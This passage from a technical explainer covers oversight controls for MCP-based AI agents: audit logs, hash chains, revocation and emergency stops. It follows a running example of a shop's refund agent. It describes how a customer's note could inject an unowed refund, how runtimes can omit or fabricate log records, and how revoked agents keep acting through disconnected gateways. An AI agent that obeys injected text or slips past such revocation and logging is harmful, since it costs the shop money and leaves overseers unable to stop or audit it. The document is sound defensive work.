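A trust score summarises an agent's past, which is weak evidence about its next call. The refund agent might follow every rule for months and have an excellent score when it reads the customer's note. The score falls only when the toolkit detects a violation. Neither the key nor the score shows whether Maya asked for this refund, so the shop would still need a way to link the agent to the user.

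Microsoft cites an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, in support of the toolkit. More than a quarter of the adversarial prompts succeeded when the model had only written instructions to follow the rules. This is evidence against relying on instructions alone, but it doesn't measure how well the toolkit performs.

The speed figures also come from Microsoft. Its *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) reports a median delay of 0.069 milliseconds per action for the full set of checks, and 0.416 milliseconds or less for 99% of actions. The test ran in a single process with no network traffic. Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds for each message exchange between agents on different machines.

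According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, it allows every call, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". It does refuse calls when an error occurs during a check. A strict mode refuses any call that isn't explicitly allowed, even when no rules are loaded, and a shop that handles refunds should probably use it.

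The toolkit also checks each call separately, so an agent allowed to read the customer database and post to Slack can post the customer list to a public channel. The company plans to add rules that cover sequences of calls. Another gap is that the toolkit doesn't withdraw credentials between tasks, so an agent that received an email credential for one job could still hold it during the next.

Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers* describes four layers, from a simple authorization proxy to a full gateway. The layers work independently, so an organization can adopt them one at a time. The company's draft specification, *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), adds signed messages and detection of changed tool definitions. It also covers session authentication, which reflects the version of MCP at the time.

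In June 2026 Microsoft added a common format for placing controls at five points in an agent's work, including tool execution. *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (Microsoft, 2026) describes these controls as deterministic, but says they can include language models acting as judges. A shop that used such a judge to check refunds would again be relying on a model that text might mislead.

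### The four prototypes compared

| Prototype | What it ties together | Who or what the shop must trust | Measured cost | Main attacks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | A call and a user's latest verified message | The gateway, the users' signing software and the runtime's choice of session | 0.006–0.030 ms per local decision | Misuse within the user's permissions, and tools that bypass the gateway |
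| A2Auth | An agent, its declared model and its approved tools | The certificate issuers, the log's operator and whoever reruns the model | About 0.62 ms per MCP call | Injected instructions, and hidden changes to closed-source tools |
| Binding Agent ID | A registered person, a program and its settings | The identity checker, the camera, the model's provider and the proof system | 15–40 s to create each proof, 14–93 ms to verify it | Bad decisions by the model, and tools added later |
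| Microsoft's toolkit | An agent's key, its trust score and the shop's rules | The machine that runs the toolkit and whoever writes the rules | 0.069 ms median, in the company's own benchmark | Harmful sequences of allowed calls, and credentials kept between tasks |

Suppose the customer's note contains a request for a $40 refund that the shop doesn't owe, on a different order. aiAuthZ would find a valid message from Maya, and A2Auth would find an approved tool. BAID would prove that the registered program ran, and Microsoft's toolkit would find an agent in good standing. All four could let the refund through unless a rule limited this task to order 1182. A gateway could enforce such a limit if the call included it in a delegation token.

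The times in the table can't be ranked because each team timed a different part of the work. The aiAuthZ and Microsoft figures exclude network time, while A2Auth's includes a signed log entry. All three are much shorter than a model's response time, so speed is unlikely to decide which one a shop adopts. BAID's delay is large enough to matter. If the refund agent took seven turns, creating the proofs would add more than four minutes. That might be acceptable for a large contract, but not for a customer waiting at the counter for a $40 refund.

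## Records that trace an action to its source

Any of the four prototypes could let through a refund that the shop doesn't owe, so Maya's employer may have to work out afterwards what happened. Suppose a customer has received $400 for a $40 lamp, and the shop's log says only "Maya issued a refund". Her employer would still have three questions:

- Which company's `create_refund` tool ran, and which version of it?
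- What had the model read before it made the call?
- Who authorized the refund, and which program carried it out?

The log doesn't contain the answers to these questions. "Maya" could mean Maya herself, one of her agents or a thief with her token. The log lacks the refund's provenance, a record of where a tool, instruction or action came from and who handled it along the way.

### A log entry for one refund

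A more useful entry for the $40 refund might look like this, with shortened, made-up hashes:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:02:07Z",
  "user": "maya@shop.example",
  "agent": "refund-agent-58",
  "client": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "server": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "tool": "create_refund",
  "tool_version": "3.2",
  "tool_definition_hash": "5d0e...",
  "arguments": { "order": "1182", "amount_usd": 40 },
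  "inputs": {
    "maya_message": "c81b...",
    "payment_record": "07fa...",
    "order_note": "e93d..."
  },
  "approval": { "grant": "g-207", "issuer": "https://login.example" },
  "result": "refund completed"
}
```

The server's address and the definition hash identify the tool, and an investigator can check the hash against the definition the employer approved. The `inputs` field lists hashes of the texts the model had read. The remaining fields record who made the request, which program acted, the approval and how the call ended. Similarly, the NSA advises logging each call's parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of results.

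Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a logging system, described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), whose entries also record which rules the system checked, hashes of the agent's own code, and a link to the log of any agent that handed over the task. The entries omit the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. When the researchers planted failures in artificial logs, a text search of a plain log for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned only that one.

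The approval field needs the most care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a made-up example of an agent that emails documents for a firm whose policy requires a grant from the authorization server. The log entry for one email names a grant, and the server has its own record that a user approved this recipient and attachment. The entry for a second email contains only a confirmation that the agent's chat interface logged, so that email breaks the policy even if someone clicked "approve".

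The host's log entry confirming the refund is weak evidence that Maya approved it, because the host could have written the entry without asking her. The grant `g-207` is stronger evidence if `login.example` kept its own record of the order and amount she approved, although that record can't show what she understood.

Draft standards don't yet require this much detail. AIMS, the IETF's draft architecture for agent identity, was a working-group document by September 2026. It lists minimum fields for an audit record, which, as Zhao points out, include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing whether a refund was for $40 or $400.

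### Inputs are not causes

Several systems collect the inputs automatically. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing provenance. After a developer adds a line of code to an MCP tool and puts a wrapper around the model, the software records the inputs and outputs of each tool call and model call. An investigator could use these records to trace the refund back to the customer's note on order 1182.

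The links show that the model read the note before it requested the refund, but they don't show that the note caused the request. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes another system that records such links, says explicitly that its links are not meant to show causation. It contrasts them with AttriGuard, which replays a call under changed conditions to infer whether the user's intent or untrusted text led to it. For example, an investigator could remove the customer's note and check whether the model still requested a refund. The result would only be a probability, since some models give quite different outputs when rerun on the same input.

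### Chaining three entries

Anyone who can edit the log could change the entry before an investigator reads it. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect, because each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

`hash(n) = SHA256(hash(n − 1), entry(n))`

Suppose the shop's log has three entries:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the payment for order 1182 | (fixed starting value) | `3fa1...` |
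| 2 | Agent refunds $40 | `3fa1...` | `b72c...` |
| 3 | Agent emails the customer | `b72c...` | `90de...` |

If someone changes $40 to $400 in entry 2, its recalculated hash might be `e518...`, which no longer matches the `b72c...` stored in entry 3. An investigator can tell that entry 2 has changed, but not who changed it or what it originally contained.

Someone who controls the whole log can avoid the mismatch by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards, which takes a fraction of a second for three entries. The new chain is internally consistent, so only someone who had kept a copy of `90de...` elsewhere could detect the change.

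Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain of 10,000 log entries by making edits and deletions at ten positions. The chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding a separate hash for each batch of 100 entries allowed these changes to be detected too. Neither method detected a complete second version of the log with a different history. Detecting that required a copy of the batch hashes outside the operator's control.

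### False, missing and lost entries

A hash chain protects a log entry only after it is written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made its runtime write false records. In 14 runs the runtime left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 chains passed verification.

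Records can also omit tool calls without anyone intending to deceive. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of 28 runs with one model lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, with no sign that any were missing.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

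A crash can also remove the newest entries, and the shorter chain will still verify. Shaw (2026) demonstrated this in *No Decision Without a Record* with Oathpost, a system that checks agents' tool calls against written rules. In one test, the database reported each entry as saved before it was safely on disk. Crashing the database five times lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per crash, and every chain still passed verification.

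Oathpost normally waits until an entry is safely on disk before it answers, and returns an error if it can't save it. With this setting, Shaw ran 70 tests with 155,946 requests. Most tests included a fault, such as a crash, a full disk or a broken network connection. Every decision that reached a client had exactly one record.

After an error, the client can either refuse the call or let it run and note the gap in a local file. Oathpost's default is to let it run, so a shop would have to change this setting to block refunds without a recorded decision.

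Saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one organisation could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second on the test laptop. A small shop would never reach that limit, but a large company with thousands of agents might.

A recorded decision also doesn't prove that the action took place. In the tests, 287 requests received no answer even though the log contained a decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second limit. Anyone reading a "refund allowed" entry therefore has to check the payments server's result before concluding that the customer received the money.

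### What signatures and receipts add

If the runtime signs each entry, someone who later rewrites the log can't produce valid replacements without the private key. But a runtime that holds the key can also sign false entries.

A signed receipt is a separate record of one tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the runtime issues exactly one receipt per call, containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A checker compares the model's statements with the receipts. If the model told Maya that it had refunded $40 but no receipt existed, the checker would detect the false claim. The receipts protect Maya from the model's mistakes but not from a dishonest runtime, because the runtime issues them.

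People often forward receipts as images, and messaging services recompress them, which invalidates an ordinary signature over the image file. Kodathala instead puts the proof inside a QR code in aiAuthZ, the gateway that ties calls to a user's signed messages. On average, 94% of the codes still verified across eight conditions, including compression, resizing, cropping and screenshots. Like aiAuthZ's other records, the codes can't settle a dispute between Maya and whoever runs the gateway.

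### Timestamps from outside the shop

An external timestamp limits how long someone has to rewrite the log unnoticed. The shop sends its latest hash to an outside timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time. The signature proves that the log up to that entry existed in that form by that time, but not that the entries were true. The authority never sees the log's contents. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log entirely under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator.

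Bindschaedler and colleagues published their batch hashes on a blockchain so that two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They estimate that this would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network for 100,000 entries in batches of 100, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one entry per second, up to 100 seconds of entries would be unprotected at any moment. Smaller batches shorten that period but cost more.

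Their whole system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an entry, compared with 20 for a plain log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. These figures come mainly from artificial workloads, and the researchers did not compare the system with a timestamping authority. They accept that such an authority may be cheaper and simpler for companies that already agree on an auditor. A shop that only wants to check its own refunds probably doesn't need a blockchain.

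### A second record of the same action

Finding an omitted or false entry in the runtime's record requires another record that the runtime didn't write. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. They then built a separate ledger that logged messages between the runtime and the model, the processes the agent started, and the files that changed. Software compared the ledger with the runtime's record. An event only in the ledger suggests an omission, and one only in the runtime's record suggests a fabrication.

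With the comparison rules fixed in advance, the software found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, but it found real omissions in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the format the researchers used. The tests covered only short coding tasks, and the method assumes that whoever keeps the ledger is honest.

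The payments company already keeps a second record of each refund, because it has to know where the money went. The table shows what this record adds.

| Problem in the shop's log | Hash chain alone | Chain with an outside timestamp | Comparison with the payments company's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old entry | Detects it | Detects it | Detects a changed refund, but not a changed approval |
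| Someone rewrites the whole log | Misses it | Detects changes made after the timestamp | Detects changed refunds |
| The runtime leaves out a refund | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The runtime records the wrong amount | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The runtime invents Maya's approval | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the payments company collected the approval |

In most cases, only the authorization server's record could expose an invented approval. Zhao therefore recommends comparing logs written separately by the agent, the authorization server and the service that carries out the action. Suppose the shop claims that a person approved every refund in December. If the grant log is complete, one refund without a matching grant would disprove the claim. To support the claim, the shop would have to match every refund on the payments company's list to a grant.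 If an hour of the grant log were lost, the comparison could not show whether refunds from that hour had been approved. Zhao did not test the method on real logs.

### What MCP supplies

Comparing logs is easier if they share an identifier for the same piece of work. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has documented where to put one. It uses the World Wide Web Consortium's trace format, which OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open-source monitoring tools, also supports. The client adds it to the `_meta` part of the refund request:

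```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e4f0a92b84d6e8a35c9017f2d6b48-5e09a7c4d1b2386f-01"
}
```

The long middle value identifies the whole operation, and the shorter one after it identifies the step that sent this request. If the payments server passes the long value to its card processor, an investigator can search for it in all three companies' logs and match the entries. This would help restore the trail that MCP's ban on passing tokens along can break.

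MCP standardises the names and format of these fields but doesn't require anyone to send or store them. *Server Context*, the documentation for MCP's Ruby library, says that the library passes the fields through unchanged. Developers have to connect them to a monitoring tool themselves.

A trace identifier does not prove who sent a request, because the sender chooses the value and anyone who has read it can put it in another request. If the delivery company copied the identifier from Maya's refund into its own call, the logs would show that call as part of her operation. The payments server therefore still has to check the token. Investigators can use the identifier to find log entries, but they need other evidence to establish who sent the requests.

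The July 2026 release of MCP deprecated the protocol's logging feature, which let a server send log messages to the client. Van Gent (2026) argues in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the proposal behind the change, that ordinary tools are mature and better suited to the job, while the feature added work for every client and server. Local servers should now write to standard error, the usual output channel for a program's diagnostic messages, and developers who need structured records should use OpenTelemetry. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows removal of the logging feature in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027.

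Little audit evidence will be lost with it. Under the July rules, a server may send log messages only if the client asks for them in its request, so a dishonest client could prevent them by not asking. The Model Context Protocol also forbids credentials and personal identifying information in these messages, so they could not have included Maya's name.

### Keeping records without exposing people

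That ban reflects a conflict between tracing actions and protecting privacy. A log detailed enough to explain one refund also shows everything Maya asked her assistant to do and when, along with customers' orders and notes. A second record creates another place where the data could leak. Zhao recommends that this record contain only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept.

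Logging hashes instead of the content helps, but a hash doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. Someone who knew the order number could hash every amount from $1 to $400 and find the one that matched. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this if the shop stores that value separately from the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep hashes in the log and store the encrypted content elsewhere. Each entry has its own key, so an auditor can be given the keys to three of 1,000 entries without being able to read the contents of the rest. Tool names and times remain readable without a key. The system calculates the entry keys from a key for the whole batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could read every entry in the batch. Deleting an entry's key doesn't make its content permanently unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can calculate the entry key again.

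Limited retention can also work with a hash chain. Kodathala's aiAuthZ deletes the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the entries. Their hashes cover a digest of the content, not the content itself, so the chain still passes verification. The shop can still use the log to show that the gateway allowed a call on a certain date. If the customer later disputed the wording of Maya's request, the shop would need someone to produce the original text, which it could then check against the digest.

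Shaw notes that the EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A refund assistant may not count as high-risk, and the shop would then have to decide how long to keep its logs by weighing the privacy of its staff and customers against the chance of a late dispute.

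## Cutting off an agent's access in an emergency

Suppose Maya's employer reads the log and finds that `refund-agent-58` is issuing 12 refunds a minute in a loop. The employer will want a kill switch, a single control that stops the agent immediately. People use the term for four different actions, and each can leave something running.

| Act | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent's process | New decisions and calls by that process | Jobs on other machines, other agents it started, and anyone else who holds its credentials |
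| Cancelling a task | One piece of work, if the server cooperates | The agent, its other tasks, and work the server can't or won't interrupt |
| Revoking credentials | New calls to servers that learn of the revocation | The process, work a server has already accepted, and calls to servers that haven't learned of it |
| Blocking calls at a gateway | New calls that pass through the gateway | The process, work already accepted, and calls by any other route |

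Even several of these acts together may not stop an action the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. Its controller then receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and watches the process exit. A worker on another machine can still pick up the message and complete the action. In the shop's case, the payments company might still pay out refunds it had accepted but not yet processed.

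### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers often rely on the stop controls in an agent framework, the software library that runs an agent's steps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks. It used small programs that contained no language model and recorded exactly when each action took effect.

In all five Python frameworks, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation if the tool ran on a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt. Asynchronous tools, which can be interrupted, stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In the sixth framework, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous tools finished their work after a cancellation.

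Pausing an agent for approval also did not stop all of its actions. Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. Rejecting the held action could not undo the other one.

Khan also built SoundGate, a program outside the framework that must approve every action before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per write. It works only if the agent has no other route to its tools, and so far only Khan has reported testing it. The framework tests show that these failures can happen but not how often, although Khan found 13 public incident reports of similar problems.

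### How long a revoked token keeps working

The simplest limit on a token is its expiry time, after which the payments server must refuse it. The token expires without any action from the employer, but this may happen too late. The agent's host may also have a refresh token, which it can use to get a new access token, so the employer has to cancel both.

With OAuth revocation, a client asks the authorization server to invalidate a token before it expires. The authorization server then has the new status, but a payments server that receives the token may not. If the token is a signed JWT, the payments server can check its signature, audience and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. These are all still correct after the revocation, so the payments server accepts the token until it expires. The OAuth revocation standard acknowledges that some servers may learn of a revocation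 later than others, as Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*.

Token introspection removes most of the delay between revoking an agent's token and blocking its calls. A payments server, for example, checks with the authorization server whether the token is still active and refuses the call if it isn't. Checking on every call adds a network trip, so a server may store the answer for a short time.

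The difference is large for an agent making 12 calls a minute:

```text
further calls = calls per minute × minutes until the server refuses the token

Server checks the token by itself, 15 minutes left:   12 × 15  = 180
Server asks for the status, answer kept for 30 s:     12 × 0.5 = 6
```

Both figures are upper estimates, based on the agent keeping the same pace, every call succeeding and nobody blocking the agent another way. They also depend on the authorization server recording the revocation immediately and the payments server allowing no extra time for clock differences. The figure of 6 applies if the payments server received an "active" answer just before the revocation. If the revocation came at a random point in the 30 seconds, the average would be about 3.

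At $40 a refund, 180 calls would cost the shop $7,200, and 6 would cost $240. Revocation doesn't reverse completed refunds, so the shop would have to recover that money separately. These figures count only refunds made after somebody revokes the token. Every five minutes the employer takes to notice the loop adds another 60 refunds, so a faster status check is of limited use if nobody is monitoring the agent.

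### Telling other services that access has changed

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one service send signed notices of security events to others, so the payments server doesn't have to keep checking. A companion standard, CAEP, defines events such as "session revoked". The sender can push each notice to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for new ones.

A delivered notice doesn't prove that the agent has lost access. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

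1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender puts a notice in its queue.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver saves it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent's calls.
6. No further actions take effect.

The researchers tested what happens if the process breaks down after the fourth stage. Two receivers each passed notices on to four gateways, and they cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and saved every notice, so the revocation looked successful to the sender. Of 225 calls in total, 112 were assigned to the four disconnected gateways, which let all of them through. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two sets of machines. Once the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every call.

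About half of the calls got through because of how the researchers divided them between the receivers, so this share is not an estimate of how often such faults occur.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent that could react to each result. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateway blocked them all. When one link failed, the agent made 344 more calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed a file or database. An employer should therefore wait for confirmation from every gateway, and check the payments company's records, before concluding that the agent has stopped.

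Adding a second route for notices helps but increases message traffic. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with a fifth of the normal notices suppressed, about 51 calls per gateway got through when gateways polled a log, compared with fewer than one when notices had a second route. With half the notices suppressed, the second route still worked well but sent more messages than the limit the researchers had set.

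### What MCP specifies

Model Context Protocol lists the standards its authorization flow is based on, and they include neither OAuth revocation nor introspection. A payments server can therefore follow the flow and still have no way to check whether a token has been revoked. The NSA criticised this, among other things, in May 2026.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also has no message that tells every server to stop serving a particular agent. It no longer has sessions, so the employer can't cut the agent off by ending one. The employer has to block the agent separately at each host, server and authorization server, unless all the agent's calls pass through one gateway.

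MCP defines a way to cancel a single request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client on a web connection cancels by closing the response stream, and a client of a local server sends a cancellation message. The server SHOULD then stop working on the request, but it MAY ignore the message if the work is finished or can't be cancelled. According to the official Ruby library's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, the library doesn't forcibly end a tool's code, so the tool has to check for a cancellation and stop itself.

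A cancellation can also arrive after the refund has gone through. The client SHOULD ignore any response that arrives after it cancels a request, so the host might discard the only message confirming that the customer was paid. The employer then needs the payments company's record to check whether the refund was made.

### Cancelling a long-running task

Some tools, such as one that processes a day's refunds, take minutes or hours to finish. MCP's Tasks extension lets the server reply at once with a task identifier and continue working in the background. The original request is then complete, so closing the connection or stopping the host doesn't stop the task.

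To stop a task, the client sends `tasks/cancel` with the task's identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server only to acknowledge this message. The server decides whether and when to stop the work, and the task may still finish successfully. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* that in the experimental version of November 2025, the server's reply to a cancellation included the task's state. Now the client has to ask for the status afterwards, and MCP doesn't require the client to do so.

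The current extension also dropped `tasks/list`, which let a client list its tasks. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains that many servers can't reliably tell which tasks belong to which caller, especially without sessions, so a list could have let one client find and cancel another's work. Removing it protects against that misuse, but it also means Maya's employer can't query the payments server for the tasks `refund-agent-58` has started.

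The host SHOULD save its task identifiers. In an emergency, they may be the only way to cancel the agent's remaining work. They also need protection, because a server may treat an identifier like a bearer token.

If the employer revokes the agent's token before the host cancels the agent's tasks, the host may be unable to send `tasks/cancel`, because a server that requires a token requires one for this message too. A gateway could avoid this by blocking new tool calls but allowing cancellations. The employer could then revoke the token once the host had sent the cancellations. If an intruder had stolen the token, though, it would be safer to revoke it immediately and ask the payments company to stop the remaining tasks.

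### Local servers and static keys

To shut down a local server, the host closes the server's input, waits for it to exit and forces it to stop if necessary. But under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), a host SHOULD restart a local server that exits unexpectedly. If the employer's technician ended only the server's process on Maya's computer, the host might restart it and let the agent retry its last request. The technician also has to stop the host or remove the server from the host's settings.

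A local server often uses a static API key from its environment, and the key may never expire. After the key is deleted from the settings, a program that is already running or a thief with a copy can still use it, so the employer has to cancel the key with the payments company. If several agents and staff tools share the key, they all lose access together.

### Delegated credentials and copied agents

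An agent may have passed some of its authority to other agents. If the refund agent used token exchange to get a token for the records agent, revoking the refund agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of agents further down the chain. Notice of the revocation would still have to reach each server.

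Cancelling everything further down can also remove access that an agent should keep. Suppose the records agent works for both Maya and Tom. If Maya's authority ends, the agent should lose access to her tasks but continue with Tom's. *VERA* (2026) therefore revokes a single link between two agents and leaves an agent active if it still has authority by another route. If the employer revokes Maya's and Tom's links at the same time, the system has to consider them together. If it checked each link separately, it would treat the other as still in place and wrongly leave the records agent active.

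Zhu and Wang add that the records agent must explicitly switch to Tom's authority, so that it can't finish Maya's work under his name. Their design also places a block at each service that could still carry out an action. In tests without real providers, an action the agent had already scheduled still took effect after a cancellation alone, or after the system retired the agent's authority only at its source. The action failed when the receiving service also had the block.

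If two copies of the refund agent share a key, revoking it stops both, even if only one is misbehaving. If each copy has its own credential, the employer can stop one without stopping the other, but has to know that a copy exists to stop it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design in which an agent's credential lapses unless its parent, the agent that created it, regularly proves that it is still active. Once the employer stops the parent, the agents it created lose access within a known time, even if nobody has a list of them. This time limit depends on accurate clocks and on keeping the parent's key safe.

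### When the status service is down

If the payments server can't reach the authorization server, it can't check whether a token is still active. It can either fail closed, refusing every call it can't check, or stay available by relying on the last status it received.

If the status service is down for ten minutes, continuing to accept requests could let the runaway agent issue another 120 refunds. Failing closed would prevent them, but it would also stop every legitimate refund. Anyone who could take the status service offline could then halt the shop's refunds, so failing closed needs a reliable status service with a backup.

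The better choice depends on the tool. The payments server could refuse refunds during an outage but keep answering questions about past payments for a few minutes. A hospital's agent that reads allergy records might need to stay available longer, because a refusal could itself cause harm. For high-impact work, Liu and colleagues suggest pausing new calls until the gateways confirm a revocation, or checking each call directly with the status service. They don't recommend one policy for every case.

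### Who may order a stop

A stop control can fail because nobody uses it or because someone misuses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates both failures with the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, which makes sense because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe. But in February 2026, riders in Massachusetts passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. Stopping an escalator without good reason can also injure people.

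With an AI agent, it is less obvious who should be able to cut off access. Maya should be able to withdraw the authority she gave, and her employer should be able to stop any of the shop's agents. The payments company should be able to block calls to its own server, even before it knows whose agent is making them. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by AI agents without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests four days later.

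A command to stop an agent should go to the gateway or authorization server, which can check who sent it and record the reason. Telling the model to shut down should not be enough, since a customer could write the same words in an order note. The Agent Identity Protocol, for example, gives the power to revoke an agent to the principal accountable for it.

Limiting each stop order to one agent, user or tool also reduces the harm if the order is mistaken or malicious. Perez describes what can happen without such limits. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

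Restarting an agent should require more checks than stopping it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a "suspended" state separate from "retired", so that an operator can stop an agent without deleting its records. A supervisor could then suspend an agent without anyone else's approval, but would need a second person's approval to restart it.

An automatic trigger can cut off an agent without waiting for a person, but it can also cut off a legitimate one. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway offered agents a decoy credential and revoked the access of any agent that used it. It cut off three hostile agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the decoy, then denied all 58 of their later requests. Other agents kept their access because each had its own identity. In another test, the gateway also cut off a legitimate agent that already had the correct key but used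 the decoy instead.

The law so far gives little guidance on these points. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may resume.

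### Published designs and their delays

Several companies offer emergency stops for agents, but few publish figures on how fast they work. Microsoft promises "immediate termination" in its toolkit but gives no measured delay. NVIDIA's design monitors agents using hardware separate from the machine they run on. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's claim that it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area. NVIDIA's software also issues new credentials when an operator restarts an agent's sandbox, so the old ones no longer work.

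The other published figures measure different things. The Agent Identity Protocol's 60-second limit for a revoked agent is a design figure. At the runaway agent's pace, it would allow about 12 more refunds. SoundGate's one-millisecond figure is the delay it adds to an ordinary action. The 39 to 59 seconds in *Optional Traps* include the time the agents took to use the decoy, so they don't show how quickly the gateway would carry out an employer's order.

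Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how long these products take to stop an agent. For the shop, such a test would have to measure the time from the employer's order to stop the agent until the last refund reached a customer, including refunds the payments company had already accepted. A vendor that measured only how long the agent's process took to end could report a few milliseconds while money was still leaving the shop's account.

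## What the controls cost developers

Somebody has to build and maintain every control, from the login page to the emergency stop. For client registration, the choice of method determines who does that work. Before Maya can log in to the payments server, its authorization server needs details about the assistant, including a name to show on the consent page and an address to send the login result to.

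Registration is harder in MCP than in ordinary OAuth because the user, not the application's developer, often chooses the service by entering a server's address in the client (Carleton, *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol*, 2025). Parecki's *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (2025) put the number of servers in the MCP registry at 2,000. If 50 client developers each had to register with 2,000 separate services, they would need 100,000 registrations.

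### Three ways to register a client

With pre-registration, the work comes before anyone logs in:

1. The assistant's developer registers it on the authorization server's website.
2. The operator of the authorization server issues an identifier, and sometimes a secret.
3. The developer builds these into the assistant, or the shop enters them in the assistant's settings.

The operator can check who the developer is, but the developer has to register again for every new service. The credentials also work with only one authorization server, so if the payments company switched servers, the assistant would need new credentials before Maya could log in again.

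Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) automates these steps:

1. The assistant sends its name and redirect address to a public registration page on the authorization server.
2. The authorization server creates a record and immediately returns an identifier.
3. The assistant saves the identifier and uses it when Maya logs in.

Client developers no longer have to contact each operator. Kenton Varda, a software engineer quoted in Willison (2025), said that practically nobody had implemented DCR before MCP and that it might be "the most important unlock in the whole spec".

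But DCR gives the operator more to do. If Maya installs the assistant on a Windows computer and then on a Mac, the authorization server stores two records, and an administrator may find thousands of records for one application. The registration page also lets strangers write to the operator's database, so the operator has to limit requests to it. Parecki adds that operators will want to delete old records but have no clear definition of "old". A client can't detect that its record has been deleted, which can leave the user unable to log in. Some clients avoid this by registering again at every login, which creates more records.

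South warns that DCR also creates anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation.

A Client ID Metadata Document is a file that the developer publishes on the web:

1. The developer publishes one file with the assistant's name and redirect addresses.
2. The assistant sends the file's web address as its identifier.
3. The authorization server fetches the file, checks it against the login request and shows Maya the consent page.

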